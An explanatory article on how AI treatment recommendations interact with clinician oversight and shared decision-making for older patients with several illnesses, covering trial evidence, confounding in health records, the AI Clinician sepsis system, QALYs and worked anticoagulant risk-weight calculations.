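# Clinician Oversight and Shared Decision-Making When AI Recommends Treatment

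## Who decides when an AI system recommends a treatment?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient advice about a particular patient. Hospitals and general practices have used simple forms of it for decades, largely to warn doctors about doses and drug interactions. More recently, doctors have begun typing questions in ordinary language into AI systems, which reply with a few paragraphs of advice, often about which medicine to start, change or stop. Doctors and patients remain free to ignore this advice, but it is less clear what each of them still has to contribute to the decision, especially when the patient is old, has several illnesses and takes many medicines.

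Multimorbidity means having two or more long-term conditions at once. Polypharmacy means taking many medicines at once, usually five or more. Jansen, Naganathan and colleagues (2016), in *Too much medicine in older people?*, call polypharmacy appropriate when its potential benefits outweigh its potential harms, although it raises the risk of adverse drug reactions, physical and mental decline, and hospital admission. When the harm or burden of a medicine outweighs its benefit, the remedy is deprescribing, the planned reduction or stopping of that medicine.

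### Diagnosis and treatment choice

A diagnosis may be hard to reach, but it is right or wrong, and a scan, a biopsy or the later course of the illness will often show which. The choice of treatment also depends on what the patient values. For example, two cardiologists who look at an 84-year-old woman's heart tracing should agree that it shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke more likely. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, would lower her chance of a stroke but raise her chance of a serious bleed. Whether she should take it depends partly on the size of those two risks and partly on how much she fears a stroke compared with a bleed and one more daily tablet. Another patient with the same tracing and the same risks could decline the drug without making an error.

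A system's score on diagnostic cases is weak evidence that its treatment advice is good, because a treatment recommendation always depends on some view of what matters to the patient, even if nobody wrote that view down.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

The oldest systems run on fixed rules that experts wrote. Many of these systems for older people draw on the published STOPP/START criteria, which list medicines that older people should usually stop and beneficial ones that doctors often leave out. One STOPP rule concerns benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, in people who fall. Software with this rule flags any record that contains both a fall and a benzodiazepine. A doctor can read the rule and see why the flag appeared. The rule does not account for anything its writers left out, such as the patient having already tried to stop twice and been unable to sleep.

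Researchers fit a statistical model to the records of many past patients, and it then gives a numerical estimate of a new patient's outcome. QRISK3 is a risk model that general practitioners in England use when they discuss statins. It estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, but a high risk does not by itself show that a drug would lower it. A treatment-effect model estimates the difference a treatment would make. PREDICT Breast, for example, estimates a woman's survival after breast cancer surgery with and without chemotherapy.

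A language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, is trained on large amounts of text and answers in free text. The medical example with the best record of use is OpenEvidence, an American platform. According to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), it uses language models to summarise an answer to a freely worded clinical question and links the answer directly to its sources. A doctor can describe the whole patient to it, including failing kidneys and falls, whereas a fixed rule could not take much of that description into account. However, the doctor has only prose to judge, with no rule to inspect and often no tested estimate of risk.

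*AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) proposes a system that combines several components. A predictive model estimates risks from the patient's record, another component retrieves options from guidelines, and a language model turns the results into an explanation for doctor and patient to discuss. The system is still a concept, illustrated with a hypothetical stroke case.

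### Five arrangements of oversight

The same recommendation can reach a patient by different routes. It is useful to distinguish them by what happens if the clinician does nothing.

| Arrangement | How it works | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician asks for advice | The clinician types a question and reads the answer | No advice appears and the treatment stays as it was |
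| The system interrupts with an alert | A warning appears while the clinician is prescribing | Depends on the design: the order waits, or it goes through with the warning unread |
| The clinician approves each proposal | The system drafts a change and the clinician accepts or rejects it | The proposal lapses |
| The clinician audits afterwards | The system acts, and a clinician later checks some or all of the cases | The treatment stands |
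| The system acts alone | The system acts and no clinician checks the case | The treatment stands |

Clinician review means that a clinician examines an AI recommendation and can reject it before the patient is treated. The first three arrangements allow for this. Auditing afterwards may protect later patients, but it does not count as clinician review because the patient has already been treated. Auditing and leaving the system alone are therefore both forms of autonomous action, in which the AI system's decision takes effect without a clinician approving that case.

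Approval of each proposal, which sounds like the safest of the five options, depends heavily on practical details such as how the proposals reach the physician. In *Intervention to Manage and Prevent Overuse of Potentially Inappropriate Medications in Dialysis* (2026), researchers used existing algorithms and a pharmacist's input to prepare deprescribing advice for physicians. Each recommendation named the medicine, gave the reason for stopping it, and offered safer alternatives and, where needed, a tapering schedule. The researchers first sent the recommendations through the hospital's electronic record, but physicians working at the dialysis clinic overlooked the messages. They then switched to fax, which the physicians found burdensome, and some faxes went missing. Finally, they listed five to eight patients in a table on a sheet that the physician could carry on the ward round, and delivered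 it at the start of each month. Before that change, some recommendations went unreviewed because no physician had seen them in time.

Utah is the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions with no doctor involved, and its medical board wants the pilot halted, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. State officials had to waive legal requirements to allow it, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). By October, four companies had pilots, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. People disagree about whether any treatment decision should be made without a doctor, and the arrangements also differ in who is legally responsible when the advice is wrong.

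### Where the patient comes in

A clinician can review every AI recommendation without consulting the patient. The dialysis study separated clinician review from shared decision-making. The physician had to agree with the AI's advice before the physician and patient decided together whether to follow it.

That joint step is shared decision-making, in which the clinician brings evidence and options, the patient brings goals and preferences, and they choose together. It requires more than informed consent, which a doctor can obtain for a decision already made. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, trace the term's earliest mention to 1982 and divide the conversation into "choice talk", "option talk" and "decision talk". Stiggelbout published a four-step version, summarised in *Professionals' preferences in prenatal counseling at the limits of viability*, that gives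 the patient's preferences a separate step. Jansen and colleagues apply four such steps to older people's medicines and show how much can go wrong at each.

Shared decision-making begins when the patient and clinician both recognise that there is a choice. This is easy to miss with medicines that the patient already takes. A new symptom or test result prompts a prescription, but often nothing comparable prompts anyone to stop one, and Jansen and colleagues report that older people may not know that stopping is possible. Patients and doctors also tend to see continuing a medicine as doing nothing and stopping it as doing something, which makes them more likely to continue. In its guidance, NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, insists that the options always include no treatment and no change. Software that displays a single recommended drug in effect skips this step,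 so the clinician has to make clear to the patient that there is a choice.

The clinician and patient then compare the options. The clinician contributes knowledge of the likely benefits and harms, and of how far the evidence applies to someone like this patient. Clinicians are not especially reliable at judging these things. According to Jansen and colleagues, both clinicians and patients typically overestimate the benefits of treatments and underestimate the harms, and evidence on the effects of stopping is limited for most medicines that older people use. Good software can probably help most at this step.

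Exploring preferences depends on information that only the patient can supply. An older patient may care most about staying independent or being less dizzy. *Effects of a shared decision making intervention for older adults*, a study of people with several chronic conditions, lists independence, symptom relief and emotional health among the goals that often outweigh the results for any single disease. People work out what they want as they learn about their options, which is why Elwyn and colleagues put information first and speak of "informed preferences". Some older patients also assume that their doctor already knows what they want, so they never say it. An AI system that works from the medical record will miss preferences that nobody has voiced. It might find those that patients do voice if clinicians followed NICE's advice to write down what the person said was important.

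The last step is the decision. The patient may make it alone, make it with the clinician, or leave it to the clinician, and all of these can count as shared provided the earlier steps took place. Jansen and colleagues note that even older people who prefer to delegate often want to talk through the options first. A decision to deprescribe is also provisional. The clinician reduces medicines in stages and watches for withdrawal effects, and the patient can change their mind.

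Practice often falls short of shared decision-making. Elwyn and colleagues cite surveys of patients' experience which indicate that decisions are generally not shared, although some clinicians say they already share them. Older people on many medicines often end up in emergency departments, in many cases because of a suspected drug effect. *Shared Decision Making with Acutely Hospitalized, Older Poly-Medicated Patients* describes shared decisions about medicines as particularly hard to achieve there, though these patients may have the most to gain from them. It would therefore be a mistake to measure AI-assisted decisions against an ideal consultation that many patients never get.

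### 271 million questions

Large numbers of clinicians now ask AI systems about treatment. On 15 October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of everyone in the United States who had used OpenEvidence as a verified clinician between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives the totals as 952,008 clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, and about 271 million questions. Active users rose from 355 in the first month to 703,265 in the last. Yesil's *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that the average user's questions rose over the same period from 18.0 a month to 39.5, or a little over one a day.

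The researchers used a language model to sort questions by purpose, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Gesund.at reports that the model sorted 38.8 million questions. Of the physicians' questions, 33.1% were about treatment and management, 14.1% about drug information, and 13.9% about diagnosis. If the treatment share held for all 172.1 million questions that physicians sent over two and a half years, about 57 million were about treatment.

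This does not match how researchers have tested such systems. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the study, points out that most published evaluations deal with diagnosis and examination questions, so the reliability of advice on choosing a drug or a dose remains largely unknown. It also reports that between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty, with oncologists lowest and emergency physicians highest. That is a sensible use of a reference tool, but it means that doctors often ask about subjects where they are least able to spot a bad answer. This invites automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. Physicians within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers, at 2.54 times their share of the workforce.

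The researchers counted queries but did not check whether the answers were correct or what happened to the patients. A query also does not always correspond to a decision, since a doctor may send five about one patient, ask out of curiosity, or look for support for a plan already made. Looking for support seems to be common. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations, found that the platform often reinforced clinicians' decisions rather than changing them. Query counts also do not show whether doctors told patients what the system had advised or asked what the patients wanted.

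The source also warrants caution. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company, as *OpenEvidence* notes. The platform is free to licensed US clinicians and relies on advertising by drug and device companies for revenue, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). These ties are a reason to want independent evidence on accuracy, though they don't make the totals wrong.

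Surveys give a better idea of how much doctors use AI in ordinary practice, though they rely on doctors' accounts of their own behaviour. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI in their work, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, the use closest to treatment advice. Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospitalists, doctors who look after inpatients. Two-thirds had taken up AI, and most of those who answered used it in fewer than a quarter of their encounters with patients.

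## Why do several illnesses at once make the best treatment hard to calculate?

For a single disease, a doctor can usually turn to a clinical guideline, in which an expert panel has weighed the trials and set out what to prescribe. A patient with five diseases has five guidelines. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) worked out on paper what following all of a patient's guidelines would involve.

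### One woman, five guidelines

The researchers' hypothetical patient was a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease that makes breathing difficult. All five conditions were of moderate severity. The researchers combined the recommendations from the leading guidelines into one plan. To try to keep it simple, they picked generic drugs with few daily doses and few side effects where a guideline left a choice, and used one drug for two conditions when they could.

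She still ended up with 12 medicines, taken in 19 doses a day at five times between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. The drugs would have cost her $406 a month without insurance. The plan also gave her 14 other things to do, such as exercising for half an hour on most days and limiting alcohol.

Some of the treatments worked against each other:

| Recommended for | Treatment | Possible effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
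| Osteoarthritis | Naproxen, a painkiller | Raises blood pressure, weakens diuretics, and adds to the bleeding risk from aspirin |
| High blood pressure | Hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic | Raises blood sugar and may weaken glyburide, a diabetes drug |
| Diabetes | Aspirin | May weaken lisinopril, a blood pressure drug |
| Osteoporosis | Calcium | May lower the blood level of alendronate, the other osteoporosis drug |
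| Osteoporosis | Weight-bearing exercise | Some people with advanced nerve damage from diabetes should avoid it |

Some of these conflicts matter less than others. Boyd and colleagues note, for example, that the diuretic's effect on blood sugar is probably small. Software can easily find conflicts that somebody has listed, but deciding what to do about them is harder. Naproxen relieves her pain this week, but the rise in blood pressure it causes does damage over years. Whether to stop the naproxen depends on how bad the pain is, how far her blood pressure rises and what else she could take, and no single-disease guideline covers all three.

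The medicines also depend on one another. She takes omeprazole, the most expensive item on the list at $94 a month, to protect her stomach from naproxen. If she stopped naproxen, she might be able to stop omeprazole too, and perhaps need less treatment for her blood pressure. Someone who checks whether each of the 12 medicines has a valid reason could approve them all and miss this. Twelve medicines make 66 pairs, and trials have tested few of them in people with these five diseases.

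Boyd and colleagues reviewed nine guidelines. Seven gave advice on treating the main disease alongside one other, but only four addressed older people with several diseases. None discussed the burden of the whole treatment plan on the patient or family. Panels have rewritten these guidelines since 2005, so the exact list of drugs is dated, but the method that produced it is still the usual one.

*Coping with complexity*, an article on patients with several illnesses, describes a similar case under more recent British guidance. Mary has high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, for which NICE recommends an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug. The drug would put her at risk of falls, low blood pressure and sudden kidney injury. NICE's advice is based on trials that found a benefit in people with diabetes or with severe, worsening kidney disease, and Mary does not resemble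 them.

### Who takes part in trials

The best evidence on whether a drug works comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets it. The two groups then differ only in the treatment and by random variation, so a difference in their health is probably due to the drug. This holds for the people in the trial, but organisers often exclude people with other serious illnesses, who are more likely to drop out, suffer side effects or die of something unrelated. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* cites a review of 305 trials of treatments for physical conditions, half of which excluded more than three-quarters of people with the condition.

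Frailty, a loss of physical reserve that makes a person slow to recover from illness or injury, is harder to study because trials seldom measure it. Wightman, Butterly and colleagues (2025), in *Frailty in randomized controlled trials of glucose-lowering therapies for type 2 diabetes*, reconstructed it from each participant's data. They divided the number of health problems each person had by the number of possible problems, which ranged from 42 to 51, to get a frailty index between 0 and 1. They could do this for only 34 of the 103 trials whose data they obtained, mostly because the others had not asked participants about limits on daily activities.

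Few of the 25,208 participants in those 34 trials were frail. In the median trial, 9.5% scored above 0.2, the usual threshold for frailty, and 0.5% scored above 0.3. Almost no one scored above 0.4, even in trials aimed at older patients.

The drugs lowered blood sugar almost as well in the frailer participants as in the others, but each rise of 0.1 on the frailty index was associated with about twice the rate of serious adverse events, whether the person was taking the drug or the comparison treatment. A frail person therefore starts with a higher risk of most bad outcomes, including those the drug prevents and those it causes. Either the added benefit or the added harm could be larger, and the trials included too few very frail people to show which.

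### From a trial result to one patient

To apply a trial to a patient, doctors and risk calculators generally use a simple formula:

**absolute benefit = baseline risk × relative risk reduction**

The baseline risk is the patient's chance of the bad outcome without treatment, and the relative risk reduction is the share of that risk that the treatment removes. The relative risk reduction is usually assumed to be about the same for everybody, while the baseline risk varies.

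In the STAREE trial, 9,971 Australians aged 70 or over who had no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia received either atorvastatin, a statin that lowers cholesterol, or a placebo. Over a median of 5.9 years, 6.0% of the statin group had a major cardiovascular event (a heart attack, a stroke, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart or death from cardiovascular disease), compared with 8.3% of the placebo group. The reported relative reduction was 30% (European Society of Cardiology [ESC], 2026).

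The formula gives 8.3% × 0.30, or about 2.5 percentage points. If 100 people like those in the trial take the drug for six years, two or three avoid an event because of it. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) reports that 37 people need treatment to prevent one event, whereas the crude percentages give about 43. The lower figure fits the yearly rates of 15.5 events per 1,000 people on placebo and 10.9 on the statin. A difference of 4.6 a year over 5.9 years comes to 27 per 1,000, or one in 37.

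Calculations of benefit become less reliable when a patient has several illnesses, partly because treatments overlap. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of stroke and two drugs each reduce that risk by 30%. The first drug lowers the risk to 7%, and the second lowers the remaining risk by 30%, to 4.9%. The second drug therefore prevents 2.1 strokes per 100 such patients, although a trial of that drug alone might have shown that it prevents three. A doctor who adds up the benefits from separate guidelines will overstate the total. Even this calculation assumes that the drugs act independently, which would need to be tested.

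### Time to benefit and competing risks

A statin's side effects and daily inconvenience can start at once, but its benefit takes time to build up. Time to benefit is how long patients must take a treatment before a stated share of them gains from it. *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Stephan, Zamperini and Cordeanu, 2026) gives the standard estimate for statins, which comes from a meta-analysis by Yourman and colleagues of eight trials in 65,383 adults aged 50 to 75. Preventing one major cardiovascular event per 100 people took 2.5 years of treatment, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4 years. Hospital Healthcare's summary of the same analysis reports that statins had prevented only 0.3 events per 100 people after one year and 2.5 after five. STAREE's yearly rates imply a little over two years for one event per 100, so the older estimate seems to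 apply to healthy people in their seventies too.

A patient may die of something else before the treatment has time to help. Statisticians call this a competing risk, because a death from cancer, for example, rules out a later heart attack. Age alone doesn't predict this risk well. Stephan and colleagues give a life expectancy of 10 to 12 years for an 80-year-old in the healthiest quarter of that age group, and 3 to 5 years for one in the least healthy quarter.

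A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It compares 100 80-year-old women in good health, who have an average of 11 years left, with 100 in poor health, who have an average of four. It assumes that all of them have STAREE's baseline risk and its 30% reduction, that they take the statin for life, and that the benefit builds up evenly over time.

| Group of 100 women | Average years left | Events per 1,000 a year without a statin | Events prevented over their remaining lives |
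|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 11 | 15.5 | About 5 |
| Poor health, same cardiovascular risk | 4 | 15.5 | About 2 |
| Poor health, three times the cardiovascular risk | 4 | 46.5 | Between 5 and 6 |

The first two rows favour treating mainly the healthy women, but they leave out the higher rate of heart attacks and strokes among frail people. In the diabetes trials that Wightman and colleagues analysed, the rate of major cardiovascular events was three times as high for each 0.1 rise on the frailty index. The third row applies that multiple, and the healthier group's advantage disappears.

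Nobody knows which of the last two rows is closer to the truth for a given woman. The answer also depends on whether the 30% reduction holds in frail people, whom STAREE did not enrol, and on how slowly the benefit begins, which matters most for people with the least time left to live. A program could do this arithmetic instantly, but it would still have to use guesses as inputs.

Competing risks can also distort the estimate of baseline risk. Some prediction models treat people who died of other causes as if they had dropped out of the study and would have had heart attacks at the same rate as everyone else. This makes little difference at 50, when few people die of other causes, but at 85 it can inflate the predicted risk considerably. Stephan and colleagues warn that current calculators may overestimate or underestimate risk in older people with multimorbidity or muscle loss.

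The best treatment also depends on which outcome is measured. STAREE's participants had fewer cardiovascular events on the statin than on placebo, but 12.8% of the statin group died or developed dementia or lasting disability, against 13.6% of the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. Patients will differ on which outcome matters more, so someone has to supply a preference weight, a number for how much the patient cares about one relative to the other, to combine them in one calculation.

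### Why health records do not remove the problem

Even when trials leave out these patients, hospitals and general practices have records of millions of them. An AI system could in principle search those records for people like the 79-year-old woman and see which treatments had the best outcomes, but the comparison could be misleading because doctors did not choose the treatments at random.

Doctors tend to give stronger treatment to sicker patients, who then do worse because they were sicker, so the treatment looks harmful in the records. This is confounding by indication, in which the reason for giving the treatment also affects the result. Researchers can adjust for severity as far as the records capture it, but a doctor may have acted on signs nobody wrote down, such as a patient's grey face or unsteady walk.

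Preventive drugs, by contrast, often look more effective than they are, because people who start a statin at 78 tend to be those who look after themselves, see their doctor regularly and expect to live long enough to benefit. Stephan and colleagues describe a study of 326,981 American veterans aged 75 or over in which those who started statins had a 25% lower death rate. The Medical Letter reports that statins had no effect on deaths from any cause in STAREE, a randomized trial. The veterans were older than the trial's participants and mostly men, but healthy habits probably explain much of the difference in results.

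The veterans study also shows that a larger sample does not remove the bias. Its margin of error was narrow, from 24% to 26%, but adding patients reduces only random error. A system trained on such data could therefore be wrong with high confidence.

Records are especially likely to mislead about deprescribing. Stephan and colleagues cite a French study in which people who stopped statins at 75 had 33% more hospital admissions for cardiovascular events than those who continued. Stopping may have caused the extra admissions, but people often stop a drug because their health is failing, so the comparison may partly be between people in decline and people who are well. In a small randomised trial among patients with less than a year to live, stopping statins improved quality of life without a significant effect on deaths.

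Test results can mislead in the same way. In very old people, low cholesterol sometimes goes with a higher death rate, possibly because malnutrition, chronic inflammation and hidden cancers all lower cholesterol. A model that only predicts who will die can use that pattern well, but a system that used it to choose treatment might class lowering cholesterol as dangerous.

Even perfect records would include too few patients to cover every combination of diseases and medicines. Twelve medicines, each either taken or not, make 4,096 possible combinations. If each of five diseases can be mild, moderate or severe, there are 243 types of patient. Together these give almost a million combinations, even without counting differences in age, kidney function or dose. Most patients fall into a few common combinations, and many of the others contain no patients at all. A statistical model can estimate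 results for these missing combinations using data from similar patients, but this assumes that the effects of drugs and diseases combine in some regular way. That assumption is in doubt for a patient with an unusual mixture.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from patient records concerned sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published a system in *Nature Medicine* called the AI Clinician, which suggested doses of both.

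The researchers used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program looks for the series of actions that earns the most reward. The data came from about 17,000 intensive care stays at a hospital in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient's measurements in each block to one of 750 typical states. They grouped doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which made 25 possible actions. The program gained 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. It then calculated which action led to the highest expected score in each state.

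The researchers then tested the policy on about 79,000 stays from other American hospitals, again using records only. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the AI Clinician would have chosen. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor use than the doctors did.

This result is open to the same objection as the veterans study. Patients with straightforward sepsis may be both easier to treat with the recommended doses and more likely to survive. Those who needed and received extreme doses were often dying. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the doses the system suggested for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense.

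In another 2019 paper, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, listed questions to ask of any such system. Two were whether it had all the information that the doctors acted on and how many patients the estimate rested on. That number can be very small, because researchers judging a policy from records rely on patients whose doctors happened to follow it. If doctors follow the policy half the time, only about one patient in a thousand will have been treated according to it for ten blocks in a row, so a database of 17,000 stays might yield 17 complete examples.

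The reward also measured only survival, so a patient who went home healthy counted the same as one who survived on a ventilator. That may be acceptable in intensive care, where death is the main and most immediate danger. For the 79-year-old woman with 12 medicines, a reward based only on survival would leave out most of what her treatment is for.

In 2022 Festor and colleagues, from the same research group, worked with clinicians to define four kinds of hazardous dosing. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous doses of three kinds than doctors had given, with no clear difference in the fourth. They then changed the reward to penalise such doses and retrained the system. In 2023 an American trial called CLOVERS compared two general approaches in 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure. One group got less fluid and earlier vasopressors, which is roughly the direction the AI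 Clinician favoured, and the other got more fluid. About 14% died in the first group and 15% in the second, no meaningful difference. This suggests that the average shift away from fluids, which looked promising in the records, saves few lives if any, but it does not refute the AI Clinician, because CLOVERS did not test doses tailored to each patient.

### How far better evidence can close the gap

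The calculation is still not hopeless. Researchers have answers to several of these objections, and some of the answers are good.

Trials are more representative than their entry rules suggest. Hanlon, Wightman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of trials of Sodium-glucose Cotransporter-2 inhibitors*, compared 25 trials of this newer class of diabetes drug with 29,544 people in Wales whose doctors had prescribed it. The median trial would have accepted only 31% of these patients, but 89% would have qualified for at least one trial. In the large trials designed to measure heart attacks and deaths, participants had nearly as many other illnesses as eligible patients in Wales, and serious adverse events occurred at about the expected rate. Guideline panels should rely most on these large trials. However, the comparison covers only people who were prescribed the drug,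 whose average age in 2024 was 64. It leaves out frail patients whose doctors had decided against it.

Researchers can also learn more from health records by using better methods, such as target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would like to run, including who could enter and when treatment would begin, then select and follow people in the records as if they had enrolled. This prevents some common mistakes, such as counting the months patients had to survive before getting a drug as a benefit of the drug. Stephan and colleagues describe an emulation from Hong Kong, published in 2024, in which starting a statin reduced cardiovascular events among people aged 75 to 84 and those 85 and over. STAREE later found a reduction in such events among people over 70, which gives the method some support. But an emulation cannot adjust for factors missing from the records, and STAREE is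 of little help in checking the result for people over 85.

The most convincing reply is to run the missing trials. Before STAREE's results were available, Stephan and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support routinely starting statins in everyone over 75, and they looked to STAREE and PREVENTABLE, another trial in older people, for an answer. STAREE has now provided part of that answer. But such trials still tend to recruit fitter older people. *Clinical Trials in Older Adults with Cardiovascular Multimorbidity* (2026) examines two trials that set out to enrol older people with several diseases. Both excluded patients with limited life expectancy, and their repeated visits probably discouraged people who depend on others for daily care.

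AI systems can already help with one part of the problem, keeping track of known conflicts. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that turns guidelines into a network linking drugs, diseases and risks. For each patient, ATLAS keeps the links that apply and marks those that depend on missing facts. It then asks about the missing facts that could change the decision, starting with the most serious risks. This addresses a weakness of one-off advice, since a patient who asks about knee pain may not think to mention a kidney problem.

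The researchers scored ATLAS mainly on whether its answers agreed with guidelines, including the STOPP/START criteria, and did not follow any patients to see how they fared. A system of this kind could find every conflict in the 79-year-old woman's plan and suggest a safer painkiller, but it could not calculate how much she would benefit from taking the remaining medicines together, because no trial has measured that in people like her.

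## Can quality of life be written into the calculation?

Any program that looks for the best treatment needs an objective, a rule that scores each possible result so that the program can compare them. The AI Clinician's developers chose survival at 90 days. An older person with several illnesses might want to live longer, but might also want to stay independent, have less pain or cope with fewer treatments. These aims often conflict, and more data will not settle the conflict. Records can show how many people on a drug lived longer and how many fell, but deciding how many falls an extra month of life is worth requires a value judgement.

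### Quality of life on average

Health economists combine length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poorer health usually counts as between 0 and 1, and being dead counts as 0. Four years at 0.5 therefore equal two years in full health. Each health state's value often comes from EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Members of the general public value the health states that patients report. Dolan (1997) derived the original British values from interviews with about 3,000 adults, who imagined spending ten years in a given state and said how many years of full health would be equally good. An answer of eight years gives that state a value of 0.8.

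On Dolan's values, a person whose only problem is moderate pain scores 0.796, and a person whose only problem is some difficulty walking scores 0.850. A stronger painkiller might rid an older woman of her pain but leave her unsteady on her feet. By this calculation, the drug would gain her 0.054 of a QALY a year, or about 20 days in full health. But if she lives alone up two flights of stairs, she may well rather put up with the pain than be unsteady on her feet.

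The average also hides how much people disagree. If half of those interviewed answer six years and the other half ten, the state gets a value of 0.8, which matches neither group's answer. NICE uses QALYs to decide which treatments the health service in England should pay for. An average is defensible there because the decision covers everyone and the public pays, but it is much harder to defend as a guide to one woman's tablets.

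EQ-5D has no question about treatment burden, meaning the work, cost and discomfort of treatment itself. The 19 daily doses in Boyd and colleagues' example would lower the woman's score only if they affected something EQ-5D measures, such as her usual activities or anxiety. People also care about things other than health. In *Patient-Centered Priorities for Older Adults in Ambulatory Care*, a study of older patients at walk-in clinics in 35 American states, about 80% said something other than their own health mattered most to them, often social activities.

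### The anticoagulant decision in numbers

A personal calculation would replace the public's values with the patient's own. The choice of whether to take an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation is a good place to try this, because it depends mainly on two outcomes:

**treat if (strokes avoided × stroke weight) > (bleeds caused × bleed weight) + burden**

The risks here come from the ELDERCARE-AF trial (Okumura et al., 2020). It enrolled 984 Japanese patients aged 80 or over, with an average age of nearly 87, whose doctors thought them unsuitable for a normal dose of anticoagulant. Half received a low dose of edoxaban and half a placebo. Each year, 6.7% of the placebo group had a stroke or a clot that blocked an artery elsewhere, compared with 2.3% of the edoxaban group. Major bleeds were more common on edoxaban, at 3.3% a year compared with 1.8% on placebo. Treating 1,000 such people for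 a year would avoid about 44 strokes (counting the other clots as strokes) and cause about 15 major bleeds.

The weights matter only relative to one another, so the stroke weight can be set at 1. A bleed weight of 0.5 then means the patient considers a major bleed half as bad as a stroke. The burden is also measured in strokes, so a burden of 10 means the patient would take daily tablets for a year only if that avoided at least 10 strokes per 1,000 people, even if the drug caused no bleeds. The recommendation reverses when the bleed weight reaches (44 − burden) ÷ 15.

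The table also includes a patient with a stroke risk of only 2% a year. Her figures are based on the assumption that the drug reduces her risk by the same share as in the trial, about 66%, and causes as many bleeds. The drug would then prevent about 13 strokes a year per 1,000 such patients.

| Yearly stroke risk without the drug | Reversal with no burden | Reversal with a burden of 10 | Reversal with a burden of 30 |
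|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7%, as in the trial | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 2% | 0.9 | 0.2 | Never worth taking |

A patient like those in the trial who doesn't mind the tablets should take the drug unless she considers a bleed almost three times as bad as a stroke. Few people would, since strokes often leave lasting disability and most people recover from a bleed in the gut. Bleeding in the brain is more serious, so a fuller calculation would weight it separately. For the patient at lower risk, the recommendation could easily be for or against the drug.

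The recommendation also depends a good deal on whose weights are used. In 2001, Devereaux and colleagues asked 61 people at high risk of atrial fibrillation and 63 physicians how many serious bleeds they would accept from a drug that prevented eight strokes per 100 people over two years. The patients would accept 17.4 on average and the physicians 10.3. If we ignore burden, these answers imply bleed weights of about 0.46 for the patients and 0.78 for the physicians. For the patient with a 2% stroke risk and a burden of only 3, the recommendation reverses at a bleed weight of 0.68, so the patients' average weight favours the drug and the physicians' counts against it.

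The risks are also uncertain. ELDERCARE-AF was a small trial, and if both its estimates were at the unfavourable end of their margins of error, the drug would avoid only 26 strokes and cause 52 bleeds. The recommendation would then reverse at a bleed weight of 0.5, even for a patient who resembles those in the trial and has no burden. Both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once, but the 2.9 in the table is less certain than it looks.

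### Two objections to medical AI

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that AI systems could take this choice of weights away from patients and replace deference to doctors with deference to computers. McDougall's example was Watson for Oncology, a since-discontinued IBM system that read a cancer patient's record and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, even if the patient had other priorities. The coloured list also looked like a set of facts, so the doctor and patient might not notice that it contained a value judgement.

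One defence is that the doctor can bring in the patient's values afterwards, when they go through the list together. McDougall replied that this leaves the patient reacting to a ranking that already exists, and that medical AI should instead be "value-flexible", so that the patient's own goals determine the order from the start. Such a system could even improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors to ask about goals they often never discuss.

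In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused evidence-based advice with decision-making. In his view, Watson only advised, and the doctor and patient still decided. That is true, but a ranking of treatments already depends on an objective. Di Nucci's distinction would fit better if a system reported only the likely results, such as 44 fewer strokes and 15 more bleeds, and left the ranking to the doctor and patient.

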